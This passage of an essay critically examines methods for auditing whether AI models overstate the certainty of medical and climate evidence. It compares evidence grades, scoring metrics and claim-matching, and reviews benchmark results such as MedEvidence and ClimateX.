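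In all three counts, estimates graded "high" were stable more often than those graded "very low", by 17 to 65 points. The order of the grades in between differs across the studies. These results give an auditor some reason to mark down a model that states a low-certainty finding as firmly as a high-certainty one, but much less reason to penalise one that confuses "low" with "very low".

### Turning grades into probabilities

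Some auditors will also want to use the 2024 figures as target probabilities. Suppose an auditor asks two models how likely each of 40 estimates, ten at each grade, is to stay within 10% of its present value. The last column of the table gives invented alternatives to the 2024 figures, with smaller differences between grades. Its top and bottom values are close to the shares observed by Gartlehner and colleagues, who defined stability differently.

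| Grade | Model A's answer | Model B's answer | Share that hold, 2024 figures | Share that hold, flatter figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Moderate | 70% | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| Low | 60% | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Very low | 50% | 15% | 15% | 55% |
| Average | 66% | 46% | 46% | 66% |

An auditor using the 2024 figures would find no error in model B and an average overclaim of 20 points in model A, and so would recommend model B. If the flatter figures are correct, that recommendation is wrong. Model A then has the right average and is never more than 10 points off at any grade, while model B underclaims by 20 points on average and by 40 on very low-certainty evidence.

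Both models put the four grades in the right order, whichever figures are true, so an auditor who scored only the order would have given the models the same score. Ranking is therefore a safer use of grades than converting them to numbers, at least until someone has measured the shares on a few thousand updated reviews instead of a few dozen.

A worse error would be to apply the figures to the wrong claim. The 15% for very low certainty is the chance that an odds ratio stays within a narrow band. The chance that the treatment works could be far higher, so a model that gives a 60% chance that a poorly studied drug has some benefit has not overclaimed by 45 points.

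The probability of a claim also depends on how plausible it was before the trials, so larger samples would not yield one correct probability per grade either. Suppose trial results are three times as likely if a drug works as if it doesn't. Someone who had given the drug a 50% chance of working should now say 75%, while someone who had given it 10% should say 25%. In *Going from evidence to recommendations*, Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) criticize GRADE for assigning the same grade regardless of this prior plausibility. They argue that a single observational study might reasonably convince a doctor who already understands how a drug works, and that a single large trial might reasonably fail to convince one who sees no way it could.

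### Experimental results as the answer key

An auditor who wants probabilities could score models against experimental results instead of grades. *EDB-Bio*, a benchmark that Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, does this with 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology. One might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Others concern the genes that cancer cells need to survive, or the genetic variants that affect human traits. For each hypothesis, the researchers withhold the result of the experiment that tested it, give the model up to 16 related results, and ask for the probability that the hypothesis is supported.

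Experiments supported exactly half of the hypotheses, and a forecaster who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly beat that. They could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, with concordance indices of 0.752 and 0.737, but their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on tens of thousands of similar items. Its best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and a concordance index of 0.820. The other two models had not had this training. When the researchers left one area out of the training, the model's probabilities there stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses.

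The two larger models may not have been as underconfident as they seem. The researchers selected items from unbalanced source data to make the split even. If most hypotheses of this kind fail in practice, a model that starts from a low probability could be well calibrated in a laboratory and still do badly on this test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking.

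The benchmark can also separate a model's starting belief from its response to evidence. Igoe and colleagues record how much each new result changes the odds a model gives, then check whether changes of that size were justified by how the hypotheses turned out. Models tended to change their odds too much. A model can therefore give probabilities that are too low overall and still overreact to each study, and an auditor who looked only at its average confidence would miss the overreaction.

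Scoring against outcomes avoids disagreements among raters and yields far more items than experts could grade. But it still requires an arbitrary cutoff. In the gene-activity items, a change has to exceed a set size and pass a significance test, so a real but smaller effect counts as unsupported. The method also needs a completed experiment that the model has not seen, and for most medical claims the next large trial is years away or not planned. A model that forecasts well can still write carelessly, so testing its probabilities wouldn't show whether its wording makes weak evidence sound strong.

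### Whether a grade is a forecast

GRADE's defenders can reply that stability is the wrong test, because a grade describes how well the existing evidence justifies a conclusion. A court's verdict may likewise change when a new witness comes forward, without the court having reasoned badly. The American heart panel's level A for beta-blockers may have been a fair reading of the old trials, even if modern treatment has made those trials a poor guide today.

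This defence fits GRADE's current definition better than its earlier ones, which made forecasts. Under the older wording, evidence was high quality if "further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the effect estimate", and low quality if further research was very likely to have an important impact. A 2018 Cochrane review, *Physical activity, diet and other behavioural interventions for improving cognition and school achievement in children and adolescents with obesity or overweight*, still used this wording. The American version that Gartlehner's reviewers applied goes further. Gartlehner and colleagues explain that its definition of strength of evidence includes the likelihood that findings will remain stable over time, so they were testing something the definition itself claims.

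Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, changed the official definition. Raters now judge how certain they are that the true effect lies beyond a threshold or within a range, and a rating does not guarantee that the point estimate is accurate. The paper uses the example of ticagrelor, a drug that might prevent one death a year among every hundred people who have had a heart attack. A rich country might pay for it even if the benefit were somewhat smaller, so its panel could be highly certain that the benefit is large enough. A poor country might require ten fewer deaths per hundred, so its panel could be highly certain that the benefit is too small. If later trials found that the drug prevented 1.3 deaths instead of one, a study with a 10% margin would count the 30% change as a failure, but both panels would still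 be right.

Conversely, an odds ratio that moves from 0.98 to 1.02 is stable by the 10% rule, even though it has changed from slight benefit to slight harm.

Mercuri and colleagues doubt that GRADE is well justified even as a description of present evidence. For instance, they find no argument for why poor blinding and suspected reporting bias should reduce confidence equally, though each lowers the grade by one level. Mercuri and Gafni want a theoretical or empirical case that the framework leads to valid recommendations, and advise restraint until there is one. A defender could reasonably answer that any workable scale has to simplify, and that raters may take off more for a worse problem, but neither point shows that the resulting recommendations are valid.

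GRADE ratings still need testing, despite the court analogy, because certainty that an effect exceeds a threshold is a belief about the world and can be wrong. If effects rated with high certainty ended up on the wrong side of their thresholds as often as effects rated with low certainty, the labels would be useless to doctors and auditors. The fair test would be to take each rating with its threshold, wait for larger and better trials, and count how often the effect stayed on the predicted side. None of these studies did that. The count of reviews that kept their direction and significance comes closest, since it uses no effect as the threshold for every review. Researchers can run the proper test once reviewers who use Core GRADE have published the thresholds that Guyatt and colleagues ask them to choose and have updated their reviews.

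## Turning grades into test items and scores

An auditor with trustworthy grades still has to turn them into questions and score the model's answers. Mistakes in either step can hide overclaiming or make a model appear to overclaim when it doesn't.

### From a graded statement to a question

The simplest test is to hide a statement's label and ask the model to supply it. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) searched three IPCC reports for complete sentences that ended in a bracketed confidence level and removed the level, which produced 8,094 statements. They chose 300 for the test, with at least five from each level in each report, and clarified by hand any terms that made no sense out of context.

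A search for labels at the ends of sentences cannot show how much of the sentence each label covers. In the IPCC sentence on rain and snowfall, "medium confidence" may apply only to the faster increase since the 1980s, but the search attaches it to the whole sentence. An auditor should split such sentences or leave them out.

The remaining words can also reveal the grade. A model that knows GRADE's standard wording could grade "probiotics may decrease diarrhoea" without knowing anything about probiotics. The auditor should present the claim as "probiotics decrease diarrhoea" and ask how good the evidence for it is. Words such as "slightly" should stay because they describe the size of the effect. "Likely" should also stay in an IPCC finding about probability, because removing it would make the claim stronger. Lacombe and colleagues left the effect of such qualifiers on the models' answers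 for later work.

Tayebi Arasteh built the claims from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) from only the topic and type of service, so that their wording could not reveal the grade. Across the whole collection, however, a simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim predicted grades with an average AUROC of 0.79. One reason is that the sources differ in vocabulary and typical grade. Auditors can run the same check on their own items. If the classifier predicts the grades well, a model may also do well from the wording alone.

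The question also has to specify what the grade applies to. One prompt in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tells the model to identify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome before it appraises the evidence. This suits GRADE, but it may make the model appraise evidence more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. A model with web access may also simply look up the grade.

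### A grade, a number or ordinary prose

The auditor can record a stated grade, a number or the expressed certainty of ordinary prose.

A stated grade is the easiest to score. Tayebi Arasteh told models to answer with exactly one of the four grades, and software searched each reply for "very low" before "low", because the first phrase contains the second. Replies without a recognisable grade counted as errors. The study excluded a model's results if fewer than half its replies contained a grade, or if a single grade made up more than 80% of them. These rules excluded six of the 22 models when the prompt gave no examples. Excluding a model for repeating one grade makes sense in a study of what models encode internally, but an audit should report the repetition, because users need to know if a model calls nearly all evidence "moderate".

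*ClimateX* instead leaves out replies that don't give one of the four levels. This made little difference because models declined to answer at most 4% of the time, but it can change scores a great deal when refusals are common. If a model grades 60 of 100 claims, gets 45 right and declines the rest, its accuracy is 75% when refusals are left out and 45% when they count as errors.

A number allows finer distinctions than four grades, provided the prompt defines what the number means. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) has the model rate how strongly the supplied evidence justifies the claim, from 0 to 100, and separately report its confidence in its own assessment, "not confidence that the medical claim is true". The first number is the one to compare with a grade. The auditor can check whether claims with higher grades get higher numbers, without converting grades into probabilities.

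To record expressed certainty, the auditor asks an ordinary question, such as whether probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics, and judges how sure the answer sounds. This method is the closest to what users see, and its results can differ from those obtained by asking the model for a number. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 mini on several sets of factual questions. On one set, the expected calibration error was 0.48 for its wording and 0.29 for its stated numbers. On another, the wording was better calibrated, with an error of 0.25 against 0.32.

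Trip Database, a search service for clinical evidence, announced in 2026 that it was testing separate scores for the strength of the evidence and the quality of the answer, each from 1 to 3. Its example question is whether an ointment with 10% salicylic acid is the same as petroleum jelly. There was almost no direct evidence, so evidence strength scored 1. The answer explained the chemical difference and stated that nobody had compared the two, so answer quality scored 3.

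### From wording to levels

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) presents the current list of GRADE's standard phrases, developed through workshops and a survey of 110 people who produce or use systematic reviews. The list includes "the evidence suggests" as an alternative to "may" for low-certainty evidence, although 57% of respondents found "suggests" unacceptable for that use. Some respondents also pointed out that readers could take "may" as "may or may not".

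The list is therefore a convention among specialists. Scientists often write "the evidence suggests" about findings they consider solid, and a model trained on their papers will probably do the same. An auditor who reads the phrase as a sign of low-certainty evidence would mark the model down for not following GRADE's wording.

Models also use many phrases that are not on the list. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to convert any hedged answer into a score from 0 to 100. They first had four large models write answers with different degrees of confidence, and five crowd workers rated each of 10,000 answers. The trained model was typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when it was asked directly for a score.

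The test favoured the method because the researchers had discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, mostly for falling too far from the average for the intended level of confidence. This removed much of the disagreement between readers. Only 64 of the 1,622 answers left for testing were meant to sound highly confident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method rates confident prose, which matters most in a search for overclaiming.

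A single score also hides differences in how readers interpret a phrase. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution, based for example on a survey of how radiologists interpret it. An auditor could do the same with grades. If 70% of readers take "there is good evidence that" to mean high certainty and 30% take it to mean moderate, a model that uses the phrase for a high-grade claim is on average 0.3 levels too cautious.

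Many auditors will ask another language model to judge the wording, but its ratings may also depend on the topic. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. Researchers in these fields do write differently, but the study notes that a model could also be using the topic as an indirect cue. An auditor can test for this by giving the model identical wording on different topics.

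Counting hedges is not an adequate substitute for evidence grades, because a text can contain as many hedges as its source and still overclaim by adding words such as "guaranteed", "completely" and "exactly". *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, found that claims that were more overstated used more of these words.

### When a paraphrase changes the certainty

Comparing two texts may be easier than rating one on a scale. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used comparison to test whether models preserve a sentence's level of certainty when they rewrite it. GPT-5.4 mini received the original and the rewrite, without labels identifying either, and judged which conveyed the main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

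The researchers checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a rough guide to the average reader's opinion, though a better one than a single person.

When five models, most of them small, paraphrased findings from scientific papers and sentences from radiology reports, they changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings and 24% to 38% of the sentences. Across these and other rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five in a row.

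Not all larger models behaved this way. When asked to rewrite scientific findings for *The New York Times*, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 32% and lowered that of 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised 15% and lowered 31%. Telling the main group of models to preserve the original certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of about 40% of the rewritten findings still changed.

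These are changes relative to the source, which may itself be wrong about the evidence, so a weaker paraphrase of an overstated result could be more accurate. To avoid this problem, an auditor could have models paraphrase Cochrane's graded statements and check whether they keep each "may" and "probably". The source sentence would fix the population and outcome, so the auditor wouldn't need to search for a matching grade. The study also suggests that if auditors use a model to remove tell-tale wording from test items, the model may change the claim.

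### Matching a free claim to a graded one

When a model answers freely, the auditor has to find a graded statement with the same population, treatment, comparator, outcome and threshold. The auditor often can't do this because ordinary prose leaves some of these details out.

Matching an AI claim to a similar but different graded finding can give the wrong verdict, as corticosteroids for covid-19 show. A review of eight trials found moderate-certainty evidence that the drugs reduce 28-day deaths by 67 per 1,000 patients with severe disease. For patients with non-severe disease, it found low-certainty evidence of 39 more deaths per 1,000 (interval from 12 fewer to 107 more).

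Suppose someone with mild covid asks about corticosteroids and a model replies that they "may increase the risk of death". If the auditor matches this answer to the statement about severe disease, it seems to contradict moderate-certainty evidence. The correct match is the statement about non-severe disease, which has the same direction as the answer and is graded low certainty, for which "may" is the standard wording. If the model had instead told this person that corticosteroids "probably reduce deaths from covid-19", matching the answer to the statement about severe disease would have given full marks to potentially dangerous advice.

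Software can easily make this mistake. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written medical guidelines, first compares claims by Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in the two together. Pairs that score at least 0.85 count as matches, and a language model judges the rest. *MedProbeBench* describes the threshold as conservative and expects it to have little effect on the results. But if "with" were changed to "without" in "systemic corticosteroids probably reduce deaths within 28 days among patients with severe covid-19", the two versions would still share 12 of 14 different words. They would score 0.86 and match automatically.

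*FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in research papers, uses a better matching rule. It splits compound statements, then accepts a match only if both claims make the same statement under the same conditions. A result under narrower conditions does not match a broader claim if the conditions missing from the broader claim could change whether that claim is true. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of the accepted matches were correct, and the system found 94.1% of the true matches. But both claims in each pair concerned the same paper, so matching a chatbot's answer to a library of reviews is likely to be harder.

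The patient's age alone can change the grade. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* lists colorectal cancer screening as a B for adults aged 45 to 49, an A for those aged 50 to 75 and a C for those over 75. A model's claim that "adults should get screened for colorectal cancer" therefore has no single grade.

A grade can still be useful when it doesn't exactly match the claim. If there is high certainty that a drug prevents at least two infections per hundred patients, there must be at least as much certainty that it prevents some. An auditor can therefore use the grade for the stronger claim as a minimum for the weaker one, but not the other way round. The auditor should also report how many claims had no usable match, because the model may be least reliable on those.

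### Converting one framework's grades into another's

To get enough test items, auditors may want to combine grades from several organisations, but this can go badly wrong, as the USPSTF's letter grades show. The letters grade recommendations, and they combine the size of a service's net benefit with the task force's certainty about it. The USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* describes certainty as the likelihood that the task force's assessment of the net benefit is correct. The table compares the USPSTF's definitions of the letters with the labels Tayebi Arasteh gave them on a four-level scale of evidence.

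| USPSTF grade | Net benefit | Official certainty | Tayebi Arasteh's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Substantial | High | High |
| B | Moderate, or moderate to substantial | High or moderate | Moderate |
| C | Small | High or moderate | Low |
| D | None, or harms outweigh benefits | High or moderate | Very low |
| I | Cannot be determined | Low | Very low |

A D means that the task force is at least moderately certain the service has no net benefit. Labelling it "very low" confuses the direction of the evidence with its strength. If a screening test has a D, a model's claim that "there is good evidence that this test does no overall good" is right, but it would count as a severe overclaim under the converted key. The claim that "nobody really knows whether this test helps" would match the key, even though the task force has reached a conclusion.

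The conversion has some justification, because the claims in the collection assert that a service is beneficial, and the evidence for that is poor when the grade is D. The study also records separately that D claims are false and I claims are undetermined. But a GRADE rating of "very low" means that the evidence leaves the effect very uncertain, which fits an I but not a D. The study also treats a sister body, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, differently, rating its findings against a service "high" if the evidence is strong.

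A C grade has a similar problem, because it requires the task force to be at least moderately certain that the benefit is small. The 19 D claims and 7 C claims make up about a fifth of the USPSTF claims. They are a tiny part of the full collection, but they matter more when the study uses the USPSTF claims to test separately whether its method works on an unfamiliar framework.

IARC's former Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", meant there was evidence that an agent was not a cancer hazard, rather than weak evidence that it was. In their 2025 test, however, Lacombe and colleagues describe IARC's groups as five levels of confidence that an agent is a hazard, with Group 4 at the bottom.

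Recording direction and certainty separately is safer. A D grade becomes the claim that a service has no net benefit, with either high or moderate certainty. The task force's published rationale may show which, and a B grade needs the same check. Even then, the scales differ, since the USPSTF notes in a comparison that it uses three levels of certainty and GRADE uses four. The task force also rates the overall balance of benefits and harms, while GRADE raters assess one outcome at a time. The date of a grade matters as well, because the USPSTF has revised the meaning of a C three times since 1998. In 2007 a C recommended against routine use, and since 2012 it has recommended offering the service selectively.

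### Choosing a score

Once each claim has a reference grade and a model grade, the auditor has to summarise how far apart the two grades are. In this invented example, four models grade eight claims, two at each level.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to very low claims | Low, low | Very low, very low | Low, low | Very low, moderate |
| Answers to low claims | Moderate, moderate | Very low, very low | Low, low | Low, high |
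| Answers to moderate claims | High, high | Low, low | Low, low | Moderate, very low |
| Answers to high claims | High, high | Moderate, moderate | Low, low | High, low |
| Exact accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.95 | Undefined | 0.20 |
| Mean signed error | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |

Exact accuracy ranks model D first, although half of its answers are two levels off. It gives the other three models the same score, even though model C does not distinguish between the claims.

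Weighted kappa takes the size of the errors into account. In its linear form, it is:

κ = 1 − (average distance from the key / average distance expected by chance)

Model A's answers are 0.75 levels from the key on average. Shuffling the same answers at random would put them an average of 1.25 levels away, so kappa is 1 − 0.75/1.25 = 0.40. Models A and B have the highest kappa. The kappa in the 2025 climate test ranks models in the same order as accuracy does, because it uses the same chance agreement for every model.

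Rank correlation measures whether better-supported claims get higher grades. It runs from −1 to 1, and models A and B score close to 1 because they almost always order the claims correctly. Shifting every grade by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so it is useful for scoring expressed certainty, where the auditor may be unsure whether "good evidence" means high or moderate.

Only the mean signed error distinguishes models A and B. To calculate it, the auditor numbers the levels from 0 to 3, subtracts the reference grade from the model's grade and averages the differences. A positive value means overclaiming, and a negative value means excessive hedging. Model A's grades are three quarters of a level too high on average, and model B's are too low by the same amount.

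A model can have a mean signed error near zero and still be inaccurate, as model D shows. In the 2025 climate test, Gemma 2B had a smaller mean signed error than Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.01 against +0.07) but chose the right label less often (34% of the time against 49%). The mean also depends on which claims are in the test. Model C places claims graded very low one level too high and claims graded high two levels too low, so it would seem to overclaim if most of the claims had very low grades. Auditors should therefore report the signed error for each grade separately, together with a rank correlation or weighted kappa.

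For free text, the signed error also depends on how the auditor converts phrases into levels. If the conversion places every phrase half a level too high, every model will appear to claim half a level more than it does. An auditor can check for this by running reviewers' own published statements through the same conversion. If those statements also seem to overclaim, the conversion is placing phrases too high.

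### Labels that the key does not have

The labels a model can choose from must also match those in the key. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tested whether models could judge how strongly small sets of AI research papers supported 96 conclusions. Human checkers had labelled each conclusion "moderate" or "weak". The paper's own system, which combined a language model with fixed rules, could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". It gave the right label for only 3% of the conclusions and seemed extremely cautious.

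To find out why, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash without the system's rules. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with how many of that label's cases it finds, then averages the results across labels. The models' average score fell from 0.530 with two labels to choose from to 0.223 with four, because every answer of "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" counted as wrong. The full system scored 0.041.

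The two extra labels therefore accounted for 63% of the gap between 0.530 and 0.041. Giving the models extra information about gaps in the evidence accounted for 1%, and the system's own rules accounted for the remaining 36%. "Uncertain" may have been the right label for some of the conclusions, but the key did not include that label, so the 63% does not show that the models judged the evidence less well.

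When the researchers counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.647, above the 0.555 it had reached with only two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash showed no such gain. The test had only 96 conclusions, and a second person had checked the strength labels of 12, so it is too early to say that offering more labels and merging them afterwards works better.

Auditors who merge labels should decide how to merge them before they see the answers. Counting "uncertain" as "weak" raised the full system's score from 0.04 to 0.30, and counting it as "moderate" raised the score for the same answers to 0.53.

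## What tests of AI models against expert grades have found

Researchers have mostly tested AI models against Cochrane reviews and IPCC reports, which together contain thousands of graded statements. Some tests give the model the underlying studies, while others make it answer from memory or let it search the web. These differences can affect a score more than which model is tested.

### Reaching a review's conclusion

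*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 models reached the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers when given the studies the reviewers had used. The benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the outcome with another, and the model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The model reads the full text of a study where the licence allows, and otherwise the abstract.

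DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Three clinicians averaged 72% on 20 questions, spending about ten minutes on each. The researchers conclude that models still lag behind experts. They may be right, but the clinicians' 60 answers leave a margin of error of at least 11 points either way, and the clinicians agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.43).

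Format errors also lowered some scores. Answers had to match one of the five options exactly, and DeepSeek V3 lost a mark for putting a correct "lower" in bold. Eight models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, rose from 44.8% to 63.2% when the prompt included three worked examples, and much of that gain probably came from learning the format.

MedEvidence tests a model's conclusions more than how certain it is of them. The researchers coded both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower". In the Cochrane review of probiotics, for example, "probably decreases" for under-fives and "may decrease" for older children would both become "lower", so a model could be equally sure of both findings without losing marks. The researchers also discarded findings where the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, which would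 be especially useful to an auditor looking for overclaiming.

Accuracy rose with each step up in GRADE certainty, which Polzak and colleagues take as a sign that models are not sceptical enough of weak studies. But much of this rise could come from differences in the mix of correct answers at each level. "Uncertain effect" is mostly the correct answer when the evidence is poor, and every model did badly on questions with that answer. Suppose a model gets 20% of those questions right and 70% of all others. If "uncertain effect" is the answer to 5% of high-certainty questions and 50% of very-low-certainty ones, the model's accuracy falls from 67.5% to 45%, even though its accuracy on each type of question stays the same.

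The more useful finding is therefore that the models were reluctant to answer "uncertain effect" and often chose "no difference" instead. No model correctly answered whether daily testing led to more infections than ten days of isolation among pupils who had been in contact with someone with covid-19. The reviewers were uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. The model also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

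Models sometimes lose credit for reasonable caution because of the answer key. Another question was whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. Two trials found no significant benefit. The third narrowly missed significance in its main analysis but found a benefit in two other analyses. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and got no credit, because the researchers had coded "no significant difference" as "no difference". Under GRADE, an important benefit can still be quite possible when a result is not significant.

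Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to grade each study before answering. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points, and models still did worse on weaker evidence. But the prompt supplied a ranking of study designs in which a single randomised trial with a narrow confidence interval earns the top grade. It did not ask the models to assess the five GRADE domains, so the result does not show how well they could apply GRADE.

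Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, covered far more reviews but made the models answer from memory. They had GPT-4o turn 8,533 Cochrane abstracts into questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". GPT-5 got 67.8% right and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. The correct answer was "yes" for 60.6% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini. The answer key also has errors. When the researchers checked 100 items by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract.

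GPT-5 often misjudged which questions lacked evidence, but Wang and Chen's results don't clearly show that it tends to give confident answers where the evidence is uncertain, as they suggest. It found only 37% of the 1,054 questions whose answer was "no evidence", and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct. Together, these rates mean that it gave this answer about 1,300 times, more often than it should have.

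### Rating the strength of medical evidence

Wang and Chen also had the models rate the quality of the evidence for each question. GPT-5 matched the key 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. The options were the four GRADE levels and "missing", which presumably means that the abstract gave no rating. These scores probably understate the models' ability, because a model given only the question has no way to determine what the abstract left out and so no good reason to choose "missing". In CalBrief, by contrast, the models could choose labels that the key lacked. Wang and Chen's key also gives each abstract a single rating, although GRADE raters assess each outcome separately.

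The American Heart Association's guidelines provided a cleaner test because the panels had assigned a level of evidence to each recommendation. GPT-4o-mini read the recommendations and rated their evidence from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.1 to 4.2 for level A, about 3.9 for level B, and 3.6 to 3.8 for recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion. The model put the levels in roughly the right order, but it rated expert opinion only about half a point below the best trials, high enough that a reader would think the evidence was fairly good.

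Even the ordering may partly reflect the guidelines' wording. These guidelines use set phrases for each strength of recommendation, such as "is reasonable" for a moderate one, and strong recommendations tend to have better evidence. Wang and Chen also report that GPT-4o-mini was 94% accurate on whether evidence supported each recommendation. But panels seldom publish advice they consider unsupported, so a model might do well on this question by nearly always outputting yes.

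### Stated grades and internal activations

Open models did much worse when Tayebi Arasteh asked them to grade clinical claims in June 2026. The 22 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and included general models such as Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, medical models such as MedGemma, and several models trained to reason before answering. Among the models that gave usable answers, median accuracy was 22.2% without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, compared with 25% for guessing among four grades. The median rank correlation between the models' grades and the reference grades was −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them.

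Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether a claim's grade could be predicted from a model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes while processing the claim. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the end of each claim and used 14,425 graded claims to train a simple classifier, which predicts the grade from a weighted sum of the activations. On new claims, the classifier's median AUROC was 0.718, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models' activations contain information about the strength of evidence that their outputs do not convey.

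However, most of that signal comes from vocabulary. The study's word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the activation classifier achieved with any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to the word-based classifier made it worse. When the activation classifier was trained on two of the study's three grading frameworks and tested on the third, its AUROC fell to 0.52. It also worked best on the smallest model, which would be surprising if it were detecting medical knowledge.

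The classifier's lead over the models' own answers is also not very impressive. Its median accuracy was 47.0%, while always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The classifier had learned from training how common each grade was in this collection, whereas the models had at most eight examples, two for each grade. The models also tended to default to one grade, which changed with the prompt. They beat the classifier only on claims graded moderate when they had no examples, and only on those graded high when they had some.

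The larger problem is where the grades came from:

| Source of the grade | Graded claims | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic database of single trials | 19,870 | 96.4% |
| Medical reversals | 395 | 1.9% |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | 1.1% |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | 0.6% |

The grades in the first row only show how the trials ranked against one another on an automatic risk-of-bias score. The top band was labelled "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". The labels would have been the same if every trial in the database had been twice as rigorous. None of these claims could be graded "high", even if a dozen other excellent trials supported it.

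A model that applied GRADE perfectly could fail this test, because it would grade a claim that a drug reduced pain on all the trials of that drug, while the answer key reflects how one trial ranked against thousands of unrelated ones. The claim seldom shows how well that trial was run. Only 346 of the 20,611 grades came from task forces of experts, and the conversion garbled some of those, including the USPSTF's D grades. The study therefore shows that these models could not predict a trial's position in an automatic ranking, but it provides little evidence of how well they match expert grades.

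### Climate confidence levels

The climate tests have a better key, because IPCC authors assigned every label. In 2023, Lacombe and colleagues used the 300 ClimateX test statements to examine GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL. GPT-4 did best, choosing the experts' label for 44% of the statements without examples and 47% with four. In 2025, Lacombe and colleagues repeated the test with newer models:

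| Model or person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on other ClimateX statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% |
| A keyword script written by o3 | 40.7% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Without search, the best 2025 model scored less than two points higher than GPT-4 did in 2023 when given examples, a difference well within the margin of error for 300 statements. Models improved greatly at most other tasks in those two years. One likely reason for the slow progress is that a single sentence, without the evidence behind it, does not contain enough information to determine its label.

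A statement's wording contains some clues to its label, as an accidental result from o3 showed. Asked to label all 300 statements at once, o3 declined because the task was too long. When the researchers insisted, it wrote a short program that assigned "high" to sentences containing "very likely", "medium" to those containing "suggest" and "low" to those containing "unlikely". The program contained no knowledge of the climate but scored within four points of GPT-4o.

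RoBERTa's result supports the same conclusion. With 355 million parameters, it is far too small to store as much of the climate literature as Gemini does, but it was trained on thousands of labelled IPCC sentences. It probably did better because it had learned the IPCC authors' usual wording and how often they use each label.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.32 is based on 25% chance agreement. If chance agreement were 35%, because some labels are more common and the model assigns them more often, the same accuracy would give a kappa of 0.21.

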